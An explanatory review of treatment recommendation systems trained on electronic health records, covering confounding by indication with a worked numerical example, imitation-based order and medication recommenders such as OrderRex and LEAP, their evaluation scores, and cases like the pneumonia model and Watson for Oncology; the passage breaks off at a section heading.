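# Treatment recommendation systems trained on patient records: confounded data, safety risks and clinical oversight

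## How treatment recommenders learn from patient records, and what confounding does to them

A treatment recommender is software that suggests treatments for a particular patient to a clinician. It is one kind of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. Other kinds include allergy warnings and dose calculators. Experts wrote the rules for many older tools by hand. Developers of newer ones often train a statistical model on electronic health records (EHRs), which contain patients' diagnoses, tests, orders, prescriptions and notes, so that the suggestions are based on what happened to earlier patients.

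Many of these suggestions concern a follow-on treatment, which a doctor chooses in light of earlier ones. It may be an added drug, a switch to a different one, a change of dose or a next line of therapy. Type 2 diabetes is a common case. Most patients start on metformin, and when it no longer keeps their blood sugar down, the doctor usually adds a second drug. Of the roughly 62,600 British patients in *Long-term outcomes following alternative second-line oral glucose-lowering treatments* (2025), 49.0% received a sulfonylurea, an older type of drug that makes the pancreas release more insulin. Another 40.8% received a DPP-4 inhibitor, which prolongs the action of gut hormones that regulate insulin, and 10.2% received an SGLT2 inhibitor, which makes the kidneys pass glucose into the urine. Guidelines differ on which drug to prefer. According to *Trends in Second-Line Initiations and Treatment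 Outcomes Across Age and Frailty Groups* (2026), the preferences of clinicians and patients often determine the choice, which varies markedly from place to place.

When a patient is still depressed after six weeks on an antidepressant, the doctor can raise the dose, add another treatment or switch drugs. The doctor will weigh how ill the patient is, whether the first drug disrupted their sleep, what they took years ago and what they are willing to try.

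### What the record holds and what it leaves out

An EHR usually contains a good account of what clinicians did, including the drug, dose and date of each prescription, the blood results, and a code for each diagnosis. It contains much less about why they did it. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* (2018), a reporting standard for research on medicines, warns that routine data may lack the indication (the condition the drug is meant to treat), the severity of the disease, any reason to avoid a drug, and the wishes of the patient and the prescriber. If a doctor did write these down, they may be in free text that an analyst cannot use.

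Various authorities recommend writing the indication on every prescription, but prescribers do not routinely do so, according to *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* (Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023). The paper reviewed 21 studies of attempts to change this. The barriers included long drop-down lists and approval systems that prescribers short of time worked around.

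Miao, Binvignat and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting TNFi switching reasons and trajectories from real-world data*, used a language model to read clinical notes in a study of 9,187 San Francisco patients who took TNF inhibitors, a class of drugs for autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. The structured data gave no specific diagnosis for 57.2% of these patients. When patients switched from one of these drugs to another, 59% of the accompanying notes appeared to contain no reason. Where the model found a reason, the most common was that the old drug had not worked (56.9%), followed by side effects (13.5%), insurance or cost (10.8%) and patient preference (8.2%).

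*Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* (Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 24,040 case histories that doctors wrote about 4,928 patients in the year after they stopped buying a particular diabetes drug. The software found both the drug and a reason for stopping it in only 625 of those notes, or 2.6%. A medical expert reread 100 notes in which the software had found no reason, and none of them gave both. This suggests that a model could recover little of the reasoning behind these decisions. The 2.6% doesn't measure how careless the record-keeping was, because many of the notes presumably dealt with other complaints.

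If a doctor's reason for choosing a drug is missing from the records, it can bias a comparison of drugs when it is also related to how the patient would fare anyway. Suppose a doctor prescribes drug B because a patient looks worse than her blood tests suggest, but he doesn't record that impression. Anyone who later compares drug B with drug A will be comparing sicker people with healthier ones. A missing reason doesn't cause this problem if it has no bearing on how patients would fare, as when a doctor prescribes drug B because she trained in a clinic that used it. Her habit even helps the analyst, who can compare her patients with similar patients whose doctors prescribed drug A.

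### Three training goals

What a model learns from such records depends on which of three targets its developers set. Any of the three could produce the same advice on a doctor's screen.

The first is to predict what the doctor will prescribe. Developers give the model each patient's history up to the moment of a decision and adjust it until its predictions match what doctors prescribed. This is called imitation, and it ignores how the treatments turned out. An imitator can save a doctor time, and where doctors generally choose well, its suggestions will generally be good. It will also copy their omissions. SGLT2 inhibitors protect the heart and kidneys as well as lowering blood sugar, yet the 2026 study of second-line prescribing cites research from several countries in which uptake was lowest among the patients most likely to benefit, including those with heart or kidney disease. An imitator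 trained on those patients' records would learn to suggest these drugs less often for them.

The second goal is to predict the outcome given a treatment. The model receives the patient's history and the drug she took, and learns to predict what happened afterwards, such as her blood sugar a year later or whether she went into hospital. To make a recommendation, the system runs the model once with drug A and once with drug B, then recommends the drug with the better predicted outcome.

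The third approach is to find the policy with the best outcomes. A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state. The usual way to learn one is reinforcement learning, which chooses a sequence of decisions to maximise a numerical reward, such as points for survival. This suits illnesses in which one day's dose changes the options for the next. When there is only one decision, the policy with the highest reward picks the treatment with the best predicted outcome, so a policy learner and an outcome predictor with the same data and the same aim will give the same advice.

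### Treatment effects and confounding

A doctor choosing between two drugs wants to know the treatment effect, which is the difference between a patient's outcome on one drug and the same patient's outcome on the other. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers compare groups of patients who took different drugs. The comparison is fair only if the groups would have had similar outcomes on the same drug. Randomised trials achieve this on average by assigning treatments at random, but Ajabnoor (2026) points out in *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* that trials often enrol selected patients under conditions unlike everyday practice. In EHR data, doctors chose the treatments, and their reasons for choosing them may also be related to how patients fared.

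Confounding by indication is the distortion that arises when the reasons for giving a treatment also affect the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives two examples. Severe depression makes a doctor more likely to prescribe an SSRI, the most common type of antidepressant, and also makes suicidal thoughts more likely, so the drug can appear to cause the thoughts. Patients with diabetes often start insulin late in the disease, when their risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin can appear to cause heart attacks. Confounding can even make a drug appear to cause the harm it was designed to avoid. Drug companies developed COX-2 inhibitors as painkillers that would be easier on the stomach. Trials confirmed that they were, according to *Generating and evaluating a propensity model using textual features*, so doctors preferred them for patients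 at risk of a stomach bleed. In raw records, that preference is enough to make the drugs look like a cause of bleeding.

*Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* (2019) reviewed 117 articles on bias in such studies and found that they mentioned confounding by indication more often than any other subtype. An analyst can adjust for the reason for a treatment if the record contains it, but cannot directly adjust for an unmeasured confounder, which is a cause of both treatment choice and outcome that the data do not record.

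### A worked example

In an invented example, 1,000 patients whose first drug has failed now receive either drug A or drug B. Of these, 400 are severely ill and 600 mildly ill. Doctors regard B as the stronger drug, so they give it to 320 of the severely ill patients and only 80 of the mildly ill ones. The other 80 severely ill and 520 mildly ill patients get A. Only severity affects the doctors' choice in this example, so among equally ill patients, chance determines who gets which drug. The table shows how many patients had a bad outcome.

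| Patients | On drug A | On drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (400) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 128 of 320 (40%) |
| Mild (600) | 52 of 520 (10%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| All (1,000) | 92 of 600 (15.3%) | 132 of 400 (33%) |

B is better than A by ten percentage points for severe patients and by five for mild patients. Yet in the bottom row B looks more than twice as bad as A, because 80% of the patients on B were severe, compared with 13% of those on A. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

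To undo it, one asks what would have happened if all 1,000 patients had taken the same drug. Take the rate of bad outcomes in each severity group, weight it by that group's share of the whole population, and add up:

Standardised risk on drug d = Σ over severity levels s of (share of patients at level s) × (rate of bad outcomes on d at level s)

This gives 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.26 for A and 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.19 for B. So A would have harmed 26% of the patients and B 19%, an average treatment effect of seven percentage points in B's favour. The crude 33% for B comes from the same sum with the wrong weights, 0.8 and 0.2, which are the shares of severe and mild patients among those who received B.

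The learners are now trained on these 1,000 records. In the first version, the EHR has no entry for severity, perhaps because doctors judged it by eye. The imitator recommends A for everyone because 600 patients got A and 400 got B. The outcome predictor also recommends A for everyone, because it estimates a 15.3% risk of a bad outcome on A and 33% on B. If doctors follow either one, 260 of the next 1,000 patients will have a bad outcome, compared with 224 when doctors chose unaided.

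When the record includes severity, the imitator and the outcome predictor make different recommendations. The imitator learns that severe patients usually get B and mild patients usually get A, and it recommends the same, which leads to 220 bad outcomes. The outcome predictor finds that B has a lower rate of bad outcomes for both severe patients (40% versus 50%) and mild patients (5% versus 10%), so it recommends B for everyone, which leads to 190. A policy learner with only this decision to make would recommend the same treatments as the outcome predictor, whether or not the record includes severity.

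| Learner | Severity not recorded | Severity recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | A for everyone (260 bad outcomes) | B if severe, A if mild (220) |
| Outcome predictor | A for everyone (260) | B for everyone (190) |

Testing a model on records held back from training, the usual method, would not expose the mistake. The forecasts of 15.3% and 33% from the outcome predictor without severity are correct, and they will stay correct for new patients as long as doctors go on choosing treatments as before. But once doctors act on the forecasts, they will prescribe A to severe patients who would have received B, and the rate of bad outcomes on A will rise from 15.3% to 26%. Scoring a recommender by its agreement with doctors is no safer. The imitator that has the severity data matches the recorded prescription for 840 of 1,000 patients, while recommending B for everyone, which would have prevented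 the most bad outcomes, matches it for only 400.

Recording severity for only some patients may not correct the comparison either. Suppose the EHR carries a code for severe illness in a random half of the severe patients, and the rest look the same as the mild ones. An analyst who adjusts for the code gets standardised risks of about 20% for A and 31% for B, so A still wrongly appears better. The outcome predictor would now recommend B for patients with the code and A for everyone else. A doctor would probably find that advice sensible because it resembles what doctors do, but following it would lead to 240 bad outcomes, more than when doctors chose the treatments alone.

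### Overlap, and the limits of adjustment

The adjustment formula needs a number in every cell of the table, so patients of each kind must have had some chance of receiving each treatment compared. Analysts call this condition overlap, or positivity. If doctors had given B to every severe patient, the table would lack the 50% risk for severe patients on A. Software might still produce an estimate. A model that assumed A always adds five percentage points of risk, as it does in mild patients, would estimate 45%, while one that assumed A always doubles the risk would estimate 80%. Both models would fit the remaining data perfectly. Even with overlap, an estimate can rest on little data. The 5% risk for mild patients on B comes from four bad outcomes among 80 people, and four more would have eliminated the difference between A and B in that group.

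Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, observe that overlap is the only one of the main assumptions that an analyst can test from the data. The assumption that no confounder is missing (unconfoundedness) has to be justified by expert knowledge of how doctors make decisions. Their own study shows how much the results depend on this assumption. They used the records of a Boston hospital to ask whether adding albumin, a blood protein, to the usual intravenous fluids prevents deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose a question whose answer was already known from pooled randomised trials, which had found no overall effect. They designed the analysis as a target trial emulation, which copies, step by step, the randomised trial that researchers would ideally have run.

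The 3,559 patients who received albumin were sicker than the 14,862 who did not. Their average score on a scale of organ failure was 6.9, compared with 5.7, and 80.2% of them needed drugs to maintain their blood pressure, compared with 41.7%. With a full set of confounders and a suitable method, the estimate was close to the trial results. Leaving out the other drugs that patients had received made little difference. But when the researchers left out the laboratory and other biological measurements, or adjusted only for social and demographic factors, the estimate was badly biased. This is fairly encouraging for intensive care, where staff measure almost everything, but an outpatient clinic that treats depression takes far fewer measurements.

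It is also unsafe to give the model everything in the record, because a confounder has to come before the treatment and the record includes measurements taken afterward. If drug B works by lowering blood sugar, a model that adjusts for blood sugar three months into treatment will subtract the benefit it should measure. The same reading would make an outcome predictor more accurate, so a developer who cares only about accuracy may well leave it in. Repeated treatment decisions make the problem harder, because the reading that results from one prescription is often the reason for the next.

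### The pneumonia model

The best-known case of this kind dates from the mid-1990s, when a large American project set out to learn whether machine learning could cut the cost of treating pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell the story; Caruana had worked on the original research. The plan was to predict each patient's chance of dying, admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler and older method. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived.)

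The team was also testing a method that produces rules a person can read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying, the opposite of what doctors would expect. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A program that equated their low death rate with low risk could have recommended sending them home, where they wouldn't get the intensive care that kept that rate low.

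This is nearly the reverse of the invented example, in which a good drug looked harmful because sicker patients received it. Here, a dangerous condition looked harmless because patients who had it received good care. The model predicted patients' outcomes under their usual care and did not compare treatments, but the project meant to use its predictions to change that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew of several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthmatics. But they decided against using the networks on patients because they had found the asthma problem only through another method that happened to display it, and could not tell what similar mistakes the networks contained. For example, if pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy protects against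 pneumonia. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They fitted a newer kind of model that can be drawn as a set of graphs, one for each factor or pair of factors. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. They could delete such a graph or redraw it by hand, but they had to use medical knowledge to decide how large the correction should be, because the data contained no group of asthmatics whom doctors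 had treated like everyone else. Caruana (2022) wrote in slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anybody uses it to decide on treatment.

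## Systems that predict the next order or prescription

Imitation is the easiest of the three training goals to set up, because every record shows what the doctor did next. Developers have used it to build two main kinds of software. Order recommenders suggest what a hospital doctor might order next for a patient, such as a drug, a blood test, a scan or a visit from a specialist. Medication recommenders take a patient's diagnoses and produce a whole list of drugs.

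### How an order recommender works

Many hospitals give their doctors order sets, which are checklists that a committee has written for common situations such as pneumonia. Order sets are slow to write and need to be kept up to date. Jonathan Chen, a physician at Stanford, wanted to generate them automatically. *OrderRex* (Chen, Podchiyska and Altman, 2015) describes a system modelled on the way online shops show customers what other buyers of a product also bought.

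As Chen, Goldstein and colleagues explain in *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, the software treats each hospital stay as a timeline of orders, test results and diagnoses. For every pair of items, it counts the patients who had both within 24 hours of each other. It uses these counts to calculate how often one item accompanies another, and whether that is more often than would be expected from how common the second item is overall.

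OrderRex displays the top ten orders ranked by frequency and the top ten ranked by strength of association, and updates both lists as the doctor adds orders. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and that 90 of them get a blood count and 60 get the antibiotic ceftriaxone. Of the other 900 patients, 720 get a blood count and 30 get ceftriaxone. The ranking by frequency puts the blood count first for pneumonia, at 90% against 60%. The ranking by association puts ceftriaxone first, because it is 18 times as common in pneumonia patients as in the other patients, while a blood count is only about 1.1 times as common.

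These counts do not reflect whether the patient got better. In the 2015 evaluation, 38% of the top ten suggestions matched orders that doctors later placed, compared with 33% for a list of the hospital's most common orders. The same counting method predicted which patients would die within 30 days, with an AUC of 0.84. As with the pneumonia model, these are forecasts under usual care and not a guide to treatment. The researchers acknowledged that their method assumes doctors' combined decisions tend towards good ones. Chen questioned this assumption in the title of a talk, "Wisdom of the Crowd or Tyranny of the Mob?", listed in Stanford's *Research in Progress (RIP)* (2015).

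A later recommender, *ClinicNet*, predicted clinicians' orders more accurately than committee-written checklists did. The checklists were therefore a poor description of what clinicians do, but this result doesn't show whether patients would be better off with the checklists or with usual practice.

### A trial on simulated patients

Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020), in *OrderRex clinical user testing*, tested the system with 43 physicians, just over half of them still in training. Each physician treated five simulated patients on a screen that resembled the hospital's record system. The five cases were a dangerously fast heart rhythm, a fever after chemotherapy, a bleeding vein in the gullet, bacterial meningitis and a clot in the lung. Each patient's condition changed depending on the physician's orders. For example, the patient with meningitis recovered if the physician promptly ordered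 a lumbar puncture and the right antibiotics, and otherwise got worse. The researchers made the recommender available to each physician in three of the five cases, chosen at random. The physicians could use ordinary search and the hospital's order sets in all five.

Four physicians graded every order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate), first separately and then by discussion. All four, including Chen, co-wrote the study. Their separate grades agreed only moderately (correlation 0.51). Each grade applied to an order at a given stage of a case, so the graders could not favour individual physicians who had used the recommender. However, they may have shared the local habits on which the recommender was based.

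With the recommender, the average grade per order was 0.11 points lower on a 20-point scale (95% confidence interval from 0.41 lower to 0.20 higher), which is close to no difference. Physicians placed about 9% more orders (a median of 16 per case, compared with 15 without it) and clicked the mouse about 10% less, but they did not finish faster. They used the suggestions in 127 of the 129 cases where they had them, and 96% said the system would be useful in their job.

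This is decent evidence that the suggestions did not lower the average quality of orders in these cases. But all five cases were emergencies with well-established treatments, where common practice and good practice are mostly the same. The scoring also left little room for harm to show up. The graders scored none of the possible orders below zero in the fever case, and only one in the lung clot case. Kumar and colleagues warn that a recommender could lead physicians to follow common practices that are not good ones, and that one extra order per case could become expensive across a health system.

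### From diagnoses to a list of drugs

In *LEAP*, Zhang, Robert Chen and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict a set of drugs from a set of diagnoses. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of about 40,000 intensive-care patients, and the records of 258,000 patients aged 50 to 90 from a medical group in Palo Alto.

LEAP builds its list one drug at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every drug, given the diagnoses and the drugs already on the list. It adds a drug and continues until it predicts that the list is complete. During training, a loss function penalises the model for giving a low probability to the drugs that the doctor prescribed:

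Loss = −Σ over steps t of log p(drug t on the doctor's list | diagnoses, drugs already listed)

The penalty for a step is about 0.1 if the model gave the recorded drug a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues trained LEAP further with reinforcement learning. The reward was zero if the model's drug list contained a known harmful combination, either of two drugs or of a drug and a disease. Otherwise, the reward was the list's similarity to the doctor's. Because the reward did not depend on patients' survival, LEAP still imitates doctors' prescriptions, though it is also trained to avoid known harmful combinations.

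In the Palo Alto records, the filter cut the share of recommended lists with a known drug interaction from 2.41% to 0.23%. A simple method that suggested the most common drug for each diagnosis produced such lists 12.06% of the time. A co-author who was training as a doctor also graded recommendations for 100 sets of diagnoses. Any list that covered every diagnosis without a harmful interaction got full marks, so a list could score perfectly even if the drug chosen for each disease was a poor one.

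Later systems used more information about patients and drugs. GAMENet (2019) added the patient's earlier hospital visits and a network of drugs that doctors often prescribe together. SafeDrug (2021) added the chemical structure of each drug and a training penalty for predicted lists with too many drug interactions. Both systems were trained on MIMIC-III, still using the doctor's list as the right answer.

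The newer systems that use language models do the same. *TreatRAG* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses existing language models without further training, so it has no training loss of its own. It lists the diagnoses and drugs from each of the patient's earlier visits, followed by the diagnoses from the latest one, and prompts the language model to complete a sentence stating what the patient should be prescribed. It also searches MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, for patients whose histories share many phrases with this patient's, and adds a few of those cases to the prompt.

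Adding similar patients raised the best model's overlap with the doctors' lists from 0.13 to 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. It also cut the share of that model's suggestions that were not valid drug codes from 73% to 33%, which is still far too high for use on patients. Liu and colleagues present the work as an early step towards clinical validation. *Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025) addresses models' tendency to recommend too many drugs, but it also scores a model by overlap with the drugs prescribed.

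### What the scores measure

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard score:

Jaccard score = (number of drugs on both lists) ÷ (number of drugs on either list)

Researchers average this score over patients or visits. If two lists are equally long, a score of 0.5 means they share two-thirds of their drugs. *User-Adaptive Meta-Learning for Cold-Start Medication Recommendation with Uncertainty Filtering* (2026) calls the doctor's list the "ground truth", as is customary in the field.

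Suppose a patient has type 2 diabetes, heart failure and high blood pressure, and her doctor prescribes metformin, a sulfonylurea, lisinopril for her heart and blood pressure, and a statin. The table compares four suggestions with that prescription.

| Suggested list | Drugs on both lists | Drugs on either list | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Copy without the statin | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
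| SGLT2 inhibitor instead of the sulfonylurea | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Pioglitazone instead of the sulfonylurea | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

For most patients like her, the SGLT2 inhibitor would be better than the doctor's choice, because these drugs reduce hospital admissions for heart failure. Yet the list with this drug scores well below the exact copy, and below the list that only leaves out the statin. It scores the same as the list with pioglitazone, a diabetes drug that can worsen heart failure.

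Scoring by drug class avoids penalising a swap between two similar drugs, but the classes that SafeDrug and similar systems use are too broad to evaluate the choice of a follow-on treatment for diabetes. These systems predict groups from the third level of ATC, an international classification of medicines, which puts metformin, sulfonylureas, SGLT2 inhibitors and pioglitazone in one group, the glucose-lowering drugs other than insulin. Both swaps in the table would therefore score 1.00, as would a list that left out the second diabetes drug.

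Comparisons between systems also depend on how finely the researchers group the drugs. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) describes a system that beat SafeDrug by 1.5% on the Jaccard score for exact drug names. For drug classes, the gain was 57.7% on F1, a related score that divides twice the number of shared drugs by the combined length of the two lists. According to the paper, the two gains are not comparable because older systems such as SafeDrug predicted only classes.

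The other common score is the drug-interaction rate, usually the share of pairs of recommended drugs that appear on a list of known interactions. Four drugs make six pairs, so one listed interaction gives a rate of about 17%. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (2026) uses a list of 1,425 pairs among 151 drugs, about one in eight of all possible pairs. The list comes from TWOSIDES, a database that researchers compiled by mining reports of side effects in people who took two drugs together.

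A low rate means fewer of the listed interactions, which is worth having. *Combating the Bucket Effect* (2025) also takes it to mean that the recommended combinations are "safer and more effective when used", but a low rate doesn't show that drugs are effective, since a single useless drug has an interaction rate of zero. A combination with a lower rate isn't always safer either. Doctors often give aspirin with clopidogrel after fitting a stent, although the combination increases bleeding, because a clot in the stent would be worse. The rate also misses the danger of pioglitazone in the table, which comes from the patient's heart failure and not from another drug.

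A more informative check uses standards independent of both the doctor's list and the system's own interaction rules. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation* also checks its recommendations against the Beers Criteria and STOPP/START, expert lists of unsuitable prescriptions for older patients. STOPP/START covers drugs that doctors wrongly leave out, too.

A high Jaccard score on patients excluded from the training data is evidence that a model can reproduce much of what doctors at that hospital prescribed for similar patients. That is a reasonable basis for software that drafts prescriptions for a doctor to correct or flags unusual ones for a second look. The score isn't evidence that the drugs helped, because its calculation doesn't use patients' outcomes. It also isn't evidence that the model was wrong wherever it disagreed with the doctor.

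### When common practice is a good guide

Imitating doctors' orders can be useful because much of what doctors know never reaches a guideline, and their orders reflect some of it. In the Stanford data, doctors ordered laxatives with opioids for joint pain, because opioids reliably cause constipation, and anti-nausea drugs with chemotherapy. A tired or inexperienced doctor can forget these additional drugs, and a list of usual orders could remind them.

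Pooling can also remove individual mistakes. If 11 doctors each have a 70% chance of choosing the right one of two treatments, and they decide independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. In the 1,000-patient example, the imitator with severity data did slightly better than the doctors it copied, because it ignored chance variations in their choices.

Stanford's Scope blog describes a test of this idea by Jason Ku Wang, Chen and colleagues, who asked whether a recommender should learn from all doctors or only from the best. They picked out doctors whose patients died less often than expected, trained one version on those doctors' patients and another on the patients of all doctors, and compared the resulting lists with clinical guidelines. For six common diagnoses, the lists based on all doctors had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91, against 0.79 to 0.84 for the lists based on the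 selected doctors and 0.65 to 0.77 for the hospital's order sets. (Here the AUC shows how well a list ranks the guideline's orders above others.)

This supports the view that doctors' pooled practice is respectable, at least for common diagnoses with guidelines. It is weaker evidence against learning from the best doctors, because the version based on all doctors learned from 5,230 patients and the other from 1,046. The larger sample may explain much of the difference.

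The majority calculation also depends on doctors making their mistakes independently. Doctors who trained together and read the same guidelines tend to make the same mistakes, and pooling cannot remove those. In the 1980s, many American doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to patients who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because they believed that suppressing these beats would prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that more than twice as many patients died on flecainide or a similar drug as on placebo. An order recommender trained on hospital records from before the trial would have suggested these drugs, and doctors would probably have agreed.

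Where practice varies, a system that imitates clinicians reproduces the habits of the place and period its data came from. Chen and colleagues ranked the orders associated with each diagnosis at Stanford in 2009 and 2012, then compared the two rankings on a scale from 0 (entirely different) to 1 (identical). Chemotherapy, which follows set protocols, scored 0.67, but pneumonia scored only 0.35. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the top orders for pneumonia included isolation and the antiviral drug oseltamivir. By 2012, antibiotics dominated the list.

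When the researchers predicted orders for 2013, training on 2012 data instead of 2009 data raised the share of correct suggestions among the top ten from 30% to 37%. Training on all the data from 2009 to 2012 was no better than training on 2012 alone. Chen's group later estimated that the relevance of such data halves in about four months. If one hospital's habits change this much in a few years, a recommender trained there may fit another hospital badly, particularly one with different patients or a different list of approved drugs. Combining records from several hospitals would only favour the habits of the largest.

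Systems that imitate past prescribing are also weak on new drugs, because a drug approved last month has hardly any prescriptions to copy, however good it is. Some developers also remove uncommon items before training. Chen and colleagues ignored any item that appeared fewer than 256 times, which cut the number of distinct items from more than 27,000 to about 3,000 but kept 95% of the entries.

*Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) shows how badly models can do on rare drugs. On MIMIC-III, logistic regression had a Jaccard score of about 55% for the most common group of drugs and 2% for the rarest. RETAIN, a neural network, scored 56% and 1%. The overall scores, 49% and 50%, hardly reflect this failure because common drugs make up most prescriptions. A new drug is rare at first, so doctors would have to start prescribing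 it without the recommender's help before the recommender began to suggest it. If doctors rely on its suggestions and developers retrain it on the resulting prescriptions, that could take even longer.

### Weisenthal's argument

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, argues that these failures come from the training goal itself. He starts from what he calls the treatment problem, which is to find the policy that gives patients the best results on average:

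Treatment problem: choose the policy π that maximises E[U]

Here U is the patient's utility, a number for how good the result is for that patient, including side effects and how much the patient minds them. E[U] is its average if doctors were to follow π. Imitation solves a different problem:

Imitation: choose the policy π that minimises the difference between π and π₀

π₀ is the policy that the recorded doctors followed, and the difference is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. U does not appear in the second formula. Suppose two hospitals gave the same drugs to the same kinds of patients, but the drugs worked in one and failed in the other. An imitator would learn the same policy from both. If the doctors already chose the best treatments, copying them would solve the treatment problem too, but nothing in the training could establish that they had.

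Weisenthal gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. If doctors in a community prescribe them based only on cholesterol levels, a system that imitates those doctors will do the same, regardless of which patients later have heart attacks.

Weisenthal still sees some value in imitation, since departing from standard practice carries its own risks. One can combine the two goals by maximising expected utility, E[U], minus a penalty for departing from what doctors do. The size of the penalty depends on how much one trusts the doctors, and Weisenthal admits that it is hard to set.

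The argument shows that imitation has the wrong target, but not that a system trained on outcomes will do better in practice. Weisenthal acknowledges that estimating E[U] from patient records requires assuming that no confounder is missing. An imitator doesn't need this assumption because it doesn't estimate treatment effects. He also notes that a clinician who carefully weighs risks and benefits using the wrong probabilities may do worse than one who doesn't attempt the calculation.

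Weisenthal applies the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers first train a language model to imitate text, then adjust it towards answers that users prefer, and neither step involves patients' outcomes. He argues that if the text came mostly from online discussions of side effects, the model's answers about statins would emphasise side effects. If the people rating its answers favoured diet and exercise, the model would favour recommending them too, even though the raters' preferences don't change how well statins work.

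Training on medical notes brings the model closer to clinical practice, but it then imitates the treatment plans that doctors wrote. Weisenthal thinks this may be more dangerous than it looks, because a model that uses medical vocabulary well will appear to reason about treatment. His objection also applies to TreatRAG, which adds the diagnoses and prescriptions of similar patients to the text, but not whether the prescriptions worked.

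A chatbot can also look up a guideline and apply it to a patient, which Weisenthal accepts may be useful. If the guideline rests on randomised trials, the advice draws on evidence about outcomes even though the model's training did not. He calls this an indirect solution and urges caution. Developers could train a system on outcomes directly by taking them from follow-up notes, which brings the problems of confounding, or by experimenting on patients, which requires the same ethical oversight as any other trial.

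### Watson for Oncology

IBM tried to avoid the faults of routine records when it developed Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Specialists there trained the system largely on synthetic cases, indicating the treatments they would choose for hypothetical patients. This removes confounding by indication, but the system then depends on the opinions of a few doctors at one hospital, and hypothetical patients have no outcomes to check those opinions against.

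In July 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM presentations from the previous year that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. According to the presentations, the problem was the training, which used a small number of synthetic cases and relied more on specialists' preferences than on guidelines. In one example, the system suggested chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab carried a prominent warning about severe or fatal bleeding.

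Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that it believed this recommendation came from a test of the system, not a real patient's care. IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to new scientific evidence and feedback from hospitals. The documents are good evidence that the software produced dangerous advice, but they do not show that any patient received the treatment or was harmed.

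## Tools that show how similar patients fared

Another kind of tool finds past patients who resemble the present one, groups them by treatment and shows how each group fared, leaving the choice to the doctor. Developers often call this "patients like mine". The systems described so far instead suggest what other doctors or, in Watson's case, a few specialists would choose.

One argument for these tools is that randomised trials often exclude people who have several diseases or take many drugs. Ng, Kartoun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics* that only a small minority of patients could have joined the trials behind their doctors' guidelines. Doctors treating the other patients draw on experience, but one doctor sees few patients who closely resemble the one being treated, while a large set of records may contain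 thousands.

### The Green Button

In 2011, doctors described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how they had searched patient records to help treat a teenage girl with lupus, an autoimmune disease. The search took too much manual work to be done routinely. Three years later, Christopher Longhurst, Robert Harrington and Nigam Shah proposed adding a green "patients like mine" button to the electronic health record (EHR) for doctors to press when no published evidence covered a patient.

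From 2017 to 2019, Stanford ran a study of a consultation service that told doctors how similar patients had fared. *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) describes its first 100 requests. A doctor emailed a question, and a physician on the team helped to specify the patients, the treatments to compare, the outcome and the period. A data specialist then looked for suitable patients among 3.1 million Stanford records or in larger databases of insurance claims. A data scientist analysed the results, and the team explained them to the doctor in person. The median wait was five days, and the researchers estimated the cost at about $550 per consultation.

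The team completed 83 of the requests: 35 compared treatments, and 48 only described what had happened to a group of patients. One descriptive report, for a child with damage to several separate nerves, summarised the diagnoses and treatments of 118 patients of similar age. The report and further tests suggested an illness following a viral infection, and the child improved on steroids and went home.

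Ten consultations changed patient care, by the doctors' own account, and 52 guided further research. None of the ten came from the 33 requests about the outcomes of approved drugs or about treatments for understudied groups. The study did not measure whether patients did better because of the service.

### How a precision cohort works

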